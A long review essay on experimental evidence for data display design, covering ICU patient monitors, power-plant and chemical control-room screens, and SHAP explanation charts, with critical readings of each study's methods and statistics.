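In intensive care, a clinician also has to find the relevant facts in a large electronic record. In *Novel Representation of Clinical Information in the ICU*, Pickering, Herasevich and colleagues (2010) treated this as a problem of designing interfaces that reduce information overload. In 2011, some of the same researchers at the Mayo Clinic, led by Ahmed, published an experiment that compared the standard record with a filtered view of one patient, which prioritized the most valuable data and grouped them by body system. Critical care doctors, from trainees to senior staff, reviewed the record of a patient described as actively bleeding and answered clinical questions about the case. The researchers expected the filtered view to reduce workload and mistakes.

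Kamaleswaran and McGregor (2016), in *A Review of Visual Representations of Physiologic Data*, list the result as positive, with lower workload. They classify the new view as a table with more than 20 variables. It had no polygon or picture of an organ, so its benefit must have come from how the data were selected and arranged. The experiment changed both together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

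A smaller experiment suggests that arranging information differently can help even when none is filtered out. Koch and colleagues had 12 nurses from a burns unit use paper mock-ups of a single combined screen and of each device's separate screen, in random order. The combined screen kept the ordinary numbers and traces and added ventilator settings, fluids and medication. The nurses answered questions more accurately and finished sooner with the combined screen.

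Filtering data, unlike gathering it in one place, can hide facts that clinicians need. The designer decides in advance which facts are important and may leave out one that matters for a patient with an unusual problem. An experiment can detect this harm only if some of its cases depend on the hidden facts.

### Choosing between patients

An overview screen has to help staff decide which patient needs attention first. For his doctorate, Görges (2011) developed a "far-view" display that combined trends, alarms and infusion pump information so that clinicians could assess unfamiliar patients from across a room. One version used bars and the other resembled a clock face. Sixteen intensive care nurses, and later 15 doctors, used both versions to decide which of two simulated patients to treat first. In the control condition, they used a commercial monitor and four separate pumps.

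Andrade and colleagues report that both nurses and doctors decided faster and more accurately with the new displays. The nurses also found them less frustrating, yet nine of the 16 preferred the conventional equipment. All but one of the doctors preferred a new display, although their workload ratings did not differ. The test covered two patients, each with a separate display, so it provides little evidence about a screen that summarises a whole ward.

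A viewer called AMP covers a whole intensive care unit. In a test outside live care, clinicians assessed the unit and completed their tasks faster with AMP than with the standard record, and they rated their workload 22.6 points lower on the NASA Task Load Index. They did not make significantly fewer errors. The estimated error ratio was 0.68, with a confidence interval from 0.36 to 1.30, so the data are compatible with a large reduction or a moderate increase. Controlled evidence of this kind is scarce. Of the 39 papers that Kamaleswaran and McGregor reviewed, only one described a display that let the user analyse more than one patient.

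### From the simulator to the ward

Faster responses are the most frequently reported benefit. Görges and Staggers found them in 18 of 31 studies, better accuracy in 13 of the 19 that reported it, and lower workload in three of eight. Andrade and colleagues, whose review partly overlaps with theirs, found faster detection or response in 12 of 16 studies and better accuracy or treatment in ten. The evidence for lower workload is weaker for displays that only redraw the same values, such as the pipe, than for Ahmed's filtered record and AMP, which spared clinicians some searching.

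These counts need care because the reviews disagree about individual experiments. In an experiment by Jungk and colleagues, 20 anaesthetists adjusted a simulated patient's circulation. Andrade and colleagues report that the anaesthetists brought it into the normal range more often with an ecological display but finished faster with ordinary trend lines. Görges and Staggers, discussing the advantages of graphical designs, list the same paper among those in which people were faster. Kamaleswaran and McGregor report that the pipe display reduced workload, whereas the other two reviews report no difference.

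Görges and Staggers suspect publication bias because 30 of the 31 studies they reviewed reported a significant advantage for the new design. No study reported calculating in advance how many participants it needed, and in studies that gave each group a different display, the groups averaged fewer than eight people. Negative results are occasionally published. At the University of Groningen, van Amsterdam had anaesthetists and residents test a monitor that showed measurements as coloured rectangles. Kamaleswaran and McGregor class a 2013 experiment by van Amsterdam and colleagues as negative, the only such entry in their table.

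Most participants also had nothing to do except watch the screen. Fleishman and colleagues (2021) gave people a second task and found that they identified abnormal vital signs faster with both the numbers and a graph of blood pressure against heart rate than with the numbers alone. In a follow-up, 30 undergraduates saw both formats while comparing letters in the middle of the screen. Moving the graph from the left to the right did not change how quickly they identified emergencies, but it cut their response time on the letters from 840 to 772 milliseconds. Students with no patient to treat are a poor substitute for clinicians, but the experiment shows that a display's layout can affect performance on an unrelated task.

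Almost all of this research took place away from patients. Of the 31 studies that Görges and Staggers reviewed, 21 took place in usability or patient-simulation laboratories, and eight more used static screens, computer simulations or paper. The other two were in hospitals, one of them in a meeting room. Kamaleswaran and McGregor's table includes nine displays that ran on live patient data, but all 21 experiments in the table used static or simulated data. These experiments could show that a simulated patient's blood pressure stayed closer to normal, but not that real patients had fewer complications or were more likely to survive. No study described here showed better outcomes for real patients.

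Real use can also expose problems that a laboratory task would miss. *Healthcare information systems* describes a heart surgery unit that replaced four devices with one integrated monitor. When a surgeon lifts the heart to feel its vessels, blood pressure can drop within moments, and the anaesthetist has to call out the correct value. The old equipment showed the pressure as a trace by default, which made the drop easy to follow. The new monitor showed it by default as a number, which updated too slowly to track the drop.

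## Fixed positions and colour codes in industrial control rooms

Like the heart surgery unit, power stations and chemical plants have replaced separate instruments with shared screens, but on a larger scale. Their old control rooms had walls of gauges, switches and warning lights that were always visible. In a computerised control room, an operator sits at a few monitors and calls up views of the plant one part at a time.

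Designers rely on two long-standing rules to keep control-room screens easy to read. The first, positional constancy, is to keep each item of information in the same place on the screen. The second is to give each colour a single meaning. This rule concerns colour semantics, which covers both the meaning a display assigns to a colour and the meaning users expect it to have. A chart explaining a model's prediction can break the first rule by sorting its bars by size, because an input's position can then change from one case to the next. Experiments give both rules some support in simple tasks, but the best-known study of plant operators changed too many things at once to show whether either rule helped.

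### Finding things by position

*The effects of positional constancy on searching menus for information* (Teitelbaum and Granda, 1983) applied the first rule to computer menus. Another menu experiment compared four arrangements: alphabetical order, most popular items first, random order, and a fixed position for each item. At first, people searched faster with the alphabetical and popularity orders. After moderate practice, they were fastest with fixed positions.

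Alphabetical order helps a newcomer guess roughly where "Print" will be in a menu, but a regular user already knows where it is. Operators use the same screens for years, so they should benefit from fixed positions at least as much as people in a short experiment.

When the contents of a screen change, keeping items sorted conflicts with keeping each one in a fixed position. If a list shows active alarms in alphabetical order, a new boiler alarm moves the condenser, pump and turbine alarms down a line, and an operator who was watching the third line now sees a different alarm.

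Research on attention also supports keeping a signal's meaning consistent. In the 1970s, Walter Schneider and Richard Shiffrin had people search displays for particular letters or digits. With consistent mapping, a character that was a target never appeared as a distractor. After long practice, people detected these targets almost automatically, and extra items on the screen hardly slowed them down. With varied mapping, a target on one trial could be a distractor on the next, and people still had to search item by item. The experiments kept a character's meaning constant but not its position, so they are better evidence for giving a colour one meaning than for giving an alarm one place.

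### Alarm tiles and alarm lists

Older control rooms have annunciators, panels of labelled tiles that light up. Each tile belongs to one alarm and never moves, so an experienced operator can tell where the problem is before reading the label. Computer systems usually show a scrolling list instead, in which new alarms push older ones off the screen. A list has room for many more alarms than a panel and shows the order in which they arrived, which can help an operator work out what went wrong first.

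Errington, DeMaere and Wade (2005), in *Supporting Key Console Operator Interactions through the Control System Interface*, observed that people could locate a problem immediately when the annunciators were beside the controls for the same section of the plant. In EPRI's *Operator Human Machine Interface Case Study* (2009), a report for the electricity industry, consultants warned that operators are likely to miss important alarms in a scrolling list when many arrive at once. They examined Gerald Gentleman Station, a coal-fired power plant in Nebraska that averaged almost 500 alarms a day, with peaks above 1,000. They considered 150 to 300 a day the most that could be managed.

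Neither team ran an experiment comparing tiles with lists, so these are professional judgements. The Nebraska figures also suggest that the plant had too many alarms, and moving them onto tiles would not make 1,000 a day manageable.

### When red means two things

In 1975 Richard Christ reviewed 42 experiments that compared colour with other visual codes. He concluded that colour can be very effective under some conditions and harmful under others. It is particularly useful for searching, because someone who knows the target is red can ignore items of other colours. This advantage shrinks as the number of red items grows. Colour can also distract people when it is irrelevant to their search.

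Early computer screens for control rooms could show only eight colours, so designers used the same colour for several meanings. *Why Gray Backgrounds for DCS Operating Displays?* (Bullemer, Reising and Laberge, 2011) gives the example of a screen on which red could mean a closed valve, a stopped pump, a measurement in alarm or a pipe carrying oxygen. An operator looking for alarms on that screen has to check every red item and work out what its colour means.

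Le Blanc, Kovesdi and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Control Room Interface Designs to Support Modernization*, tested the effect of colour separately from other design changes. They tested twelve operators from a nuclear plant that was replacing the controls of its liquid waste system, and ten provided usable response times. Nuclear plants conventionally use red and green to show whether a valve is open or closed and whether a pump is running. The researchers drew the same screen in four versions, with valves and pumps in either red and green or white and grey, and pipes in either grey or several muted colours. The operators answered questions about still images of the screen, but had to press a different key if they saw an alarm.

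| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Say whether a valve is open or a pump is running | Faster with red and green parts, but with more errors |
| Predict what opening or closing a valve would do | Fastest with grey parts and coloured pipes |
| Notice an alarm | Fewer misses with grey parts, no difference in speed |

In the simplest task, the familiar red and green made people faster but less accurate, although the researchers had expected them to improve both speed and accuracy. The colours gave no benefit in the harder task. The alarms were the same red as the valves, which is a straightforward explanation for the alarm result. That result supports giving alarms their own colour, but it does not show that red and green valves would make an alarm in another colour, such as magenta, harder to notice.

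The differences in accuracy are also less certain than they look, because the researchers tested them by pooling all the operators' answers, which treats several answers from one person as if they came from different people. A later journal article from the same laboratory, *Evaluation of color in digital nuclear power plant control room displays*, reports that the conventional colours had a small advantage in simple tasks and none in complex ones. It found no strong evidence for or against any colour scheme.

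### Why control rooms turned grey

Many newer control rooms have light grey screens on which bright colours appear only when something is abnormal. The Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, a group of chemical and refining companies, universities and suppliers led by Honeywell, did much to promote this design. Bullemer and colleagues explain the reasons for it. Black screens produced so much glare that plants dimmed their control rooms, and working in the dark makes people sleepy on a 12-hour shift. Pale screens allow brighter lighting. Grey leaves more colours free to stand out than a tinted background does, which also helps people with colour-vision deficiencies, who may confuse an item with a tinted background.

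This argument is based on general research on vision and alertness, not on a comparison of operators using grey and black screens. It is also not a case for removing all colour. Le Blanc and colleagues' results suggest that doing so would have a drawback, since muted colours on the pipes helped operators predict what a valve would do.

The background colour may matter less than the debate about grey implies. Xie and Liu (2025), in *The Impact of Color Combinations on Recognition Efficiency and Visual Fatigue*, tested 54 colour combinations for industrial alarms on 15 people. Reaction time depended mainly on the foreground colour, and the background had a relatively small effect. This is better evidence for bright alarms than for any particular background. In Automation World's *The Great Graphics Debate*, Ian Nimmo, a former director of the consortium's programme, traces the preference for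 grey to NASA research that found it was the best background colour.

Operators' preferences are a poor guide to how well they will perform with a display. In an experiment with a simplified nuclear plant simulator, reactor company employees and industry consultants preferred a high-contrast design with traditional colours. No design produced better performance than the others, and participants did no better with the one they preferred.

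### Overview and detail screens

A control room panel gave operators an overview without any effort. Designers arrange computer screens in levels to restore that overview. EPRI describes four levels: an overview of everything the operator is responsible for, a screen for controlling each unit, a closer view of part of a unit, and diagnostic screens for troubleshooting.

The operator moves between levels. Suppose the overview shows that one furnace's temperature is drifting. The operator opens the furnace's screen, sees that fuel flow has risen, and selects the fuel valve to check its setting and recent history. After correcting the valve, the operator checks the overview to see whether the change has disturbed anything else. This last step is easy to skip if the detail screen has covered the overview, so designers often give the overview its own monitor.

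An operator with only detail screens can become absorbed in one problem and miss another. One of the operators in Nebraska said that when he was busy he had to trust the automatic controls with everything else, because he had no time to check the numbers on other screens. With an overview, he could check it all at a glance. Research for the nuclear industry, based partly on site visits and simulator studies, found two related problems with moving between screens. Operators paid less attention to the plant while managing the display, and under heavy workload they avoided opening screens that might have held important information.

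An operator with only an overview can see that something is wrong but may not be able to tell why. The new screens that the consultants tested in Nebraska included an overview but no detail screen for the deaerator, a vessel that removes dissolved gas from the boiler's water. Two operators who used the new screens first missed a sticking valve that controlled the deaerator's water level. The consultants acknowledged that a proper deaerator screen would have helped.

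Small systems may not need separate display levels. Le Blanc and colleagues fitted all the waste evaporator's remotely operated equipment, with its controls, on one screen.

### The Nova Chemicals study

The most cited evidence for these designs comes from a petrochemical site in Joffre, Alberta, where Nova Chemicals runs three ethylene plants. The two older plants opened in 1979 and 1982 and have conventional screens. The third started production in 2000 with a design based on the consortium's research. In 2004 the company and the consortium compared operators from one of the older plants with those from the new one.

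*ASM Outperforms Traditional Interface* (2006), an article by Errington in the trade magazine Chemical Processing, describes a study of 21 volunteer operators. Ten used the conventional screens and 11 used the new ones. All had several years of experience with their own screens. Each group worked on a detailed training simulator of its own plant, using consoles with eight screens. The plants' training coordinators prepared matching upsets based on past incidents at the site. Errington and colleagues recorded when the operators first noticed a problem and how long they took to locate it and to solve it.

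| Measure | Conventional screens | New screens |
|---|---|---|
| Problems detected before the first alarm | 10.0% | 47.7% |
| Problems solved | 70.0% | 95.5% |
| Mean time to complete a scenario | 18.1 minutes | 10.6 minutes |

These are large differences, and the new group's times also varied less. If the screens made no difference, a gap in times this large would arise by chance about three times in 1,000. (The paper gives the probability as below one in 1,000, which does not match its own test statistic.)

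Each operator faced nine scenarios, but the published times cover only four. The percentages of attempts solved are also consistent with four scenarios per person, for example 28 of 40 attempts with the conventional screens and 42 of 44 with the new ones. Results from the other five scenarios could make the new screens' advantage look larger or smaller.

The comparison cannot show what caused the advantage, because the new screens differed from the old in at least six ways:

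- Operators could see several levels of detail at once.
- Graphs of recent values were always visible.
- Selecting an item automatically opened the related displays.
- Alarms appeared on the plant diagrams and on the navigation tabs.
- Designers used colour sparingly, mainly for abnormal conditions.
- Operators could open procedures and alarm documentation from the screen.

Any one of these could account for most of the gain, and some may have contributed nothing. Errington and colleagues single out the simultaneous views and the built-in graphs as the key differences. The study is a particularly weak test of colour, because the conventional screen they describe already used red for values in alarm, although it also used green for pipes, labels and valves in automatic mode. It is no better as a test of fixed positions, because the researchers did not compare them with changing ones.

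The groups worked in different plants as well as with different screens, and the researchers did not assign operators to plants at random. One plant was built two decades later, which may have made a matching fault easier to handle there. The researchers tested the operators' knowledge and recorded their experience, and Errington describes the groups as equally skilled. These checks cannot rule out differences in how the plants recruited and trained people. For instance, both plants used simulators for training, but operators at the new site had extensive simulator training before it opened. The consortium also helped pay for the test of its own design.

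The study team estimated that the new screens could save a plant about 800,000 dollars a year. It calculated this from the simulator results and records of past incidents and their costs, and did not observe any such saving at the plant.

### A second test, with mixed results

EPRI's test in Nebraska was smaller, but every operator used both designs. Eight operators ran four scenarios with the plant's old graphics and with new ones that had an overview, built-in graphs, little colour and scales marking each value's normal range. Half of them used the old graphics first. The designs made no difference to how long the scenarios took.

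In one scenario, an air damper (a flap that regulates airflow to the boiler) stuck while the operator was reducing the plant's output. Six of the eight operators noticed the fault with the new graphics, and three noticed it with the old. The order in which they used the two designs matters because everyone met the same fault twice.

| Operators who noticed the stuck damper | First attempt | Second attempt |
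|---|---|---|
| Old graphics | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| New graphics | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The first attempts are the fairer comparison, because nobody had yet seen the fault, and they clearly favour the new graphics. But each group had only four people, and other faults did not show the same pattern. Operators noticed a different stuck damper sooner with the old graphics. In the most demanding scenario, two operators missed a sticking turbine valve with the new graphics, and one missed it with the old. One operator with each design let the plant's output fall to zero.

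The report nevertheless concludes that the new graphics significantly help operators recognise and deal with abnormal situations. Its investigators worked for the company that published the handbook on which the design was based, and much of their evidence is operators' enthusiastic comments. But the test may have understated the benefits, because the operators had used the old graphics for years and the new ones for only a few hours, on a simulator that could not reproduce all their functions.

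The same report presents the Nova Chemicals results as evidence for "high-performance" graphics because the screens followed many of the principles in the 2008 handbook. The experiment tested only the whole package, but a reader could easily take the results as proof of each principle, including grey backgrounds.

### What the standards recommend

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes NUREG-0700, the guidelines its staff use to review the design of a nuclear plant's controls and displays. The third revision, *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara and Fleger, 2020), is the latest the NRC lists. It covers alarms and the large displays that a whole crew shares, among other subjects. For other process industries, the International Society of Automation has ISA-101, a standard for operator screens. *Going Gray* (Lynch, 2020), a trade article, presents grey screens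 as an application of the standard's guidelines.

A recommendation in a standard may be based on experiments, convention or the judgement of experienced engineers. A design that complies with it follows accepted practice, but compliance does not show that operators will perform better. Standards are still useful where experiments are lacking, because a plant cannot test every colour choice before it opens.

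Le Blanc and colleagues found that much of the colour guidance in the previous revision of NUREG-0700 was open to interpretation. They also found that two recommendations in the wider human-factors guidance conflict. Designers should keep the colours users expect, which in a nuclear plant means red and green for valves, but should not use the colour of danger for an ordinary condition. Le Blanc and colleagues think the valve colours have little basis beyond industry habit.

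The habit may still matter during a changeover, because most nuclear plants replace their controls in stages and operators work with old panels and new screens in the same room. If only the screens are grey, red means an alarm on the screen and an ordinary valve position on the panel beside it. Le Blanc and colleagues tested operators on screens alone, so they did not measure how many mistakes this mixture would cause.

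## Bar, waterfall and force plots of the same explanation

A designer can draw the SHAP values of one prediction as a bar chart, a waterfall plot or a force plot. All three show the same numbers, so an experiment that compares them tests the drawing rather than the explanation. In the largest such comparison, people understood plain bar charts at least as well as waterfall and force plots. They answered questions about the charts but made no decisions with them, so the result doesn't show whether any of the charts improves an operator's work.

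### How each chart draws the numbers

In an invented example, a fraud model's average score is 30 out of 100. One transaction scores 50 because a new account adds 30 points, a small purchase subtracts 20 and a mismatched address adds 10. The table shows where each contribution starts and ends on the three charts.

| Input | Contribution | Bar chart | Waterfall plot | Force plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
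| New account | +30 | 0 to 30 | 20 to 50 (top row) | 20 to 50 |
| Small purchase | −20 | 0 to −20 | 40 to 20 (middle row) | 50 to 70 |
| Mismatched address | +10 | 0 to 10 | 30 to 40 (bottom row) | 10 to 20 |

In the bar chart, every bar starts at the same zero line and points right if its input raised the score or left if its input lowered the score. The viewer can compare lengths directly, but has to add the contributions to the base value of 30 to get 50.

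A waterfall plot does this addition for the viewer. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) explains that each bar starts where the previous one ended, so the stack runs from the average prediction to the prediction for the case. The bars are sorted by size with the largest at the top, so the viewer has to start reading at the bottom. The intermediate totals have no meaning of their own, because the model never gave this transaction a score of 40 or 20 and a different order of rows would produce different totals.

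A force plot puts all the contributions in one row. Inputs that raised the prediction are to the left of the predicted value, inputs that lowered it are to the right, and the largest on each side are closest to it (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025, *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*). The base value is only a mark on the axis. In the example it falls at 30, inside the new account's block. To see how the score got from 30 to 50, the viewer has to subtract the total width of the blocks on the right (20) from the total width of those on the left (40).

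Waterfall and force plots use red for contributions that raise the prediction and blue for those that lower it. Red has the opposite meaning in ELI5, which Kaufman and colleagues describe as a program that lists contributions in a table, with green for positive and red for negative. In SHAP's own summary of many predictions, as *AcME* (2021) explains, red and blue show whether the input itself had a high or low value. An analyst who uses this summary alongside a waterfall or force plot therefore has to remember two meanings for red, which the control-room rule of one meaning per colour is meant to prevent.

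Sorting by size also changes the order of the inputs from case to case, and the scale can change too. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), eight participants who used SHAP plots said the charts confused them. They complained about the number of bars and said the inconsistent scaling had fooled them. The plots drew long bars even when every contribution was small, so an operator working through a series of cases could easily mistake a long bar for a large contribution.

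### What people understood from each chart

Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, tested the three charts online. They trained a model to predict Boston house prices from 12 inputs, such as the crime rate and the number of rooms. Each participant used one chart to answer nine questions about one house, then a different chart to answer the same kinds of question about another. The researchers analysed answers from 267 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree.

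Of the nine questions, two were about which inputs mattered most, four were about whether inputs raised or lowered the price, and three required people to combine contributions, for instance to work out the joint effect of two inputs. Waterfall and force plots should help most with the last three, because they show how the contributions add up to the prediction.

Participants did worse with force plots than with bars. The coefficients that Collaris and colleagues report imply that a typical participant answered about 87 per cent of the basic questions correctly with bars and 77 per cent with a force plot, averaged over first and second use. On questions about combining contributions, the figures are about 49 and 40 per cent. On questions about whether inputs raised or lowered the price, accuracy was about 44 per cent with both charts. Participants also took longer to answer the basic questions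 with a force plot.

The deficit appeared when people saw the force plot first, but not when they saw it second, after practising similar questions with a bar chart or a waterfall plot. Operators might also overcome the difficulty after a few cases, although the experiment was too short to show what happens with regular use.

Waterfall plots did no better than bars when shown first, even on questions about combining contributions. As the second chart, they did slightly better than bars on those questions and on the ones about direction. Collaris and colleagues suggest that the extra information may have helped people, but that the effort of reading it cancelled the benefit. They recorded answers and times but not where people looked, and they propose eye tracking to test this. They also note that the force plot was the only chart with a horizontal layout, so the layout, rather than the idea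 of opposing forces, may explain its poor results.

Participants rated the force plot as less informative than the bar chart, and those who found a chart more informative tended to answer more questions correctly. Collaris and colleagues treat the low rating as a partial cause of the wrong answers. But participants rated the charts after answering, so they may have rated the force plot poorly because they had just struggled with it.

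Whichever chart they used, participants had trouble when asked what would happen to the predicted price if a certain input increased. Overall, 91 per cent said that the price would rise or fall, but the right answer was that one cannot tell, because a SHAP value compares the input's present value with the average case and does not give the effect of raising the input further. Collaris and colleagues suspect that people relied on common sense, such as the belief that more crime lowers house prices. This misreading is more serious than the differences between the charts, since an operator could act on it, for example by advising a customer to change something that would not change the score.

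Collaris and colleagues expected experienced people to benefit more from the complex charts, but they found little sign of it. They conclude that their advice applies to users of any skill level. That is a strong claim for a study that measured skill by questionnaire and did not recruit people who use such charts at work. The questionnaire rated "cognitive skills" by agreement with statements such as preferring complex problems to simple ones, which reflects enjoyment of thinking more than ability.

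### The redesigned charts

Collaris and colleagues thought three features of the standard charts were counterintuitive: red for positive contributions, a waterfall plot read from bottom to top, and a force plot with positive contributions on the left. They repeated the experiment with redesigned waterfall and force plots and analysed data from 279 new participants. The new waterfall plot ran from top to bottom. The new force plot had positive contributions on the right, which also made the inputs appear to pull the prediction instead of pushing it.

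The researchers describe only these changes. They criticise the colours but do not mention replacing them, so the follow-up cannot be used as a test of colour.

The new designs brought no notable improvement. People in the second experiment did slightly worse on the basic questions, even with the bar chart, which had not been redesigned. This suggests that the two samples differed a little, so comparing old and new scores directly is unreliable. A better comparison is how far each chart fell short of the bar chart within its own experiment. On that measure the force plot seemed to improve, but the change was not statistically significant.

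There is no sign that reading the waterfall plot downwards helps, though a small benefit remains possible. A benefit from the force plot's new direction is plausible but unproven, and nobody could separate it from the effect of the changed image. Collaris and colleagues nevertheless write that the force plot was consistently worse in their tests, which their first experiment supports better than their second. Their milder recommendation, to use bar charts because they are simpler and work about as well, fits both experiments.

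Neither experiment measured decisions, and a person can read a chart correctly and still follow a wrong prediction. Participants did not bid for a house or judge whether the predicted price was right, and no group saw the prediction without a chart.

### Printing the contributions

Kaufman and colleagues found a smaller difference between waterfall and force plots. They showed each of 438 people one of six displays, all explaining the same seven loan recommendations. The displays that showed input contributions used the same values in the same order, even if the original tools would have calculated them differently. People had to say whether the model would approve the loan, which input mattered most and which inputs pushed towards yes or no.

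| Display | Comprehension score |
|---|---|
| LIME: bar chart, with a probability bar and a table | 41.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 |
| ELI5: coloured table | 36.3 |
| Graphs of how the prediction changes with each input | 23.9 |
| Anchors: if-then rules | 23.0 |

The four displays that state each input's contribution are within five points of one another, and the two that leave the viewer to infer it are far behind. The questions asked about contributions, which favoured the first four. Still, a follow-up supports the idea that stating values helps, because comprehension rose by about two-thirds of a standard deviation when the researchers added explicit values to the graphs in the fifth row. For these questions, showing the contributions mattered more than which of the usual charts displayed them.

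The bar chart came first here too, although its probability bar and table may have contributed. Participants' comments suggest why the extra content of a waterfall or force plot may not help. When asked which features had helped them understand the model, 186 people mentioned colour, 109 mentioned bars and only 16 mentioned the base value. Another 52 named the base value among the least helpful features.

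People who understood the model better trusted it slightly less and were more likely to notice that it favoured men. A designer who chose whichever of these displays produced the most trust would have picked the graphs in the fifth row, which people understood poorly.

### Text instead of a chart

*The explanation dialogues* (2025) examined what explanations European data-protection law requires. Several experts in the study found a SHAP plot confusing, and one thought plain text would be easier for an average consumer.

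Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, tested this preference with 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Participants read about fictitious patients and saw a model's estimate of each one's risk of stomach or gullet cancer. Everyone saw some estimates with a SHAP bar chart. For other patients, half the participants saw a chart and half saw sentences based on a simpler method, Occlusion-1, which resets one input to a healthy baseline and records how much the prediction changes. For instance, some participants read that difficulty swallowing had increased the risk by 30.793 per cent relative to no difficulty.

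Both groups felt they understood the text better than the SHAP chart. The public rated their understanding at 6.6 out of 10 for the text and 5.6 for the chart, and the students rated theirs at 6.7 and 6.2. But the text and the chart differ in explanation method as well as format. A fairer comparison is between the two versions of Occlusion-1, which contain the same numbers. The public preferred the text version, while the students showed no significant preference.

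On an objective test, however, participants did little better than chance at picking the correct description of a percentage in the explanation from four options. They did no better with Occlusion-1 than with SHAP. The researchers did not compare text with charts on this test, but they cite an experiment by Szymanski and colleagues in which lay users preferred visual explanations yet misinterpreted them more often than text. Preferences thus differ between studies, and people can prefer the format they understand less well.

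### Revealing the reasons in steps

Yao's (2026) master's thesis at Leiden University, *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, tested how explanation format affects people's decisions. Seventy participants judged whether 25 short news items were true or fake, before and after seeing a model's advice. The explanations were SHAP values, shown as coloured highlights on the words of the item. Each participant judged five items in each of five conditions: no AI, the prediction only, all the highlights at once, the strongest 24 highlights revealed three at a time, and the same sequence with a warning that the model could fail. Yao chose the items so that the model was wrong about ten of them.

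| Condition | Final answers correct | Final answer matched wrong advice | Final answer matched right advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.4% | – | – |
| Prediction only | 70.6% | 60.7% | 91.4% |
| All highlights at once | 70.0% | 61.4% | 91.0% |
| Highlights in steps | 73.1% | 58.6% | 94.3% |
| Highlights in steps, with warning | 71.7% | 52.1% | 87.6% |

Static highlights had no visible effect on accuracy or over-reliance compared with the prediction alone. They did slow people down slightly, from a median of 2.6 seconds on the advice screen to 4.0 seconds. People's confidence also rose more with the highlights.

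The evidence is inconclusive on whether revealing the highlights in steps makes people less likely to adopt wrong advice. In the table, participants moved towards wrong advice in 31 of 140 trials with the sequence and 46 of 140 with static highlights. Part of this gap arose by chance, because participants' first answers, given before they saw any advice, matched the model's more often in the sequential condition, leaving fewer people to persuade. Among those who initially disagreed with wrong advice, the estimated odds of adopting it were 0.71 times as high with the sequence, with an interval from 0.40 to 1.27, so the data are compatible with a large reduction or a modest increase.

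The static version highlighted every available word, while the sequence stopped at 24 words, and people spent almost twice as long on the sequence. If the sequence does help, the cause could be the order, the shorter list or the extra time. The warning may have made people more sceptical of all advice, since they followed both right and wrong advice less often.

### Red, blue and green

None of these experiments compared two versions of an explanation that differed only in colour. Kaufman and colleagues report that some participants found red for positive contributions counterintuitive in both SHAP plots. The researchers switched to purple and green in a later display, partly to suit colour-blind users, but did not test the new colours against the old. Rago and colleagues used red and blue for SHAP and red and green for Occlusion-1, so the colours changed with the method.

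Whether red seems natural probably depends on what the model predicts. Rago and colleagues' charts used red for inputs that raised the risk of cancer, which fits the usual association of red with danger. Kaufman and colleagues' loan task used red for inputs that favoured approving the loan, so a single default cannot suit both. Designers could instead choose colours by whether an outcome is good or bad for the person concerned, but that would need testing too.

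Research on other displays is only indirectly relevant. In *What Color Scheme is More Effective in Assisting Readers to Locate Information* (2024), 30 people searched for information in colour-coded articles. They took 4.35 seconds with schemes that included red and 4.23 seconds with schemes that did not, and their accuracy was about the same. Many called the red too bright and distracting. However, the task was searching text, and an eighth of a second is a small delay if red helps an operator notice a strong reason. *Subjective visualization experiences* (2023) found that colour and orientation strongly affected which ordinary charts people called readable and trustworthy, but it did not measure how well people read them.

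There is even less evidence about people with colour-vision deficiencies. *How Helpful is Colour-Cueing of PIN Entry?* (2014) gives an estimate that 8 per cent of Western European men have such a deficiency, and notes that most colour blindness involves red and green. Collaris and colleagues recruited only people without visual impairments. Four of Rago and colleagues' participants reported colour blindness, too few to analyse separately.

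The most common form of colour blindness makes red and green hard to tell apart, which is a reason to prefer SHAP's red and blue to the red and green on the fraud analysts' screen. The risk of misreading also depends on whether anything besides colour shows the direction of a contribution. A bar chart shows it by which side of the zero line the bar is on, a waterfall by which way the bar points, and a force plot by which side of the prediction the segment is on, so someone who confuses the two colours can still read these charts. Yao's highlighted words had no second cue, so a participant who could not tell the colours apart could not have known which words counted towards "fake" and which towards "true".

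## Explaining one prediction or summarising the whole model

A SHAP chart usually explains one prediction, but the same values can also summarise a model. If a designer averages the size of each input's contribution over many cases, ignoring the signs, the result is a ranking of the inputs that matter most overall. This invented example uses four transactions:

| Transaction | Contribution of a new account | Contribution of a mismatched address |
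|---|---|---|
| A | +40 | +5 |
| B | −10 | +5 |
| C | 0 | +30 |
| D | +30 | 0 |
| Average size | 20 | 10 |

The global ranking puts account age first. An analyst who applies it to transaction C gets the wrong reason, because the address raised that score and account age had no effect. But the ranking also shows how heavily the model relies on account age, which a local explanation of one case would not reveal. This could warn the analyst that the model may miss fraud on old accounts.

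Few experiments directly compare explanations of a single prediction (local) with summaries of the whole model (global). Their results mostly favour local explanations when the model is right, but in every experiment the two kinds of explanation also differed in ways other than scope.

### Loan and hiring decisions

Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed data from 242 people in two of their own online experiments. These people had seen either a local feature attribution or what Cau and Spano call a "model-centric" explanation.

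The loan data came from Cau and Spano's *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025). Participants approved or rejected eight loan applications with the help of a model's prediction and its confidence. The researchers told them the model was 83 per cent accurate, but chose the applications so that it was right about only five of the eight. The hiring data came from a second experiment by the same researchers, *The Influence of Curiosity Traits and On-Demand Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025), in which people screened job applicants.

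When the model was right, people with local explanations were more likely to decide correctly. The odds ratio was 1.46, which means that their odds of being right (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 1.46 times as high. The standard error implies a 95 per cent interval from about 1.05 to 2.04, so the advantage could be very small. The published coefficients give these rates of correct decisions:

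| Model's confidence | Model-centric explanation | Local explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 49% | 59% |
| High | 73% | 81% |

Local explanations therefore added 8 or 9 percentage points, not the "about 6%" given in the paper's text. The model's stated confidence made a much bigger difference than the type of explanation.

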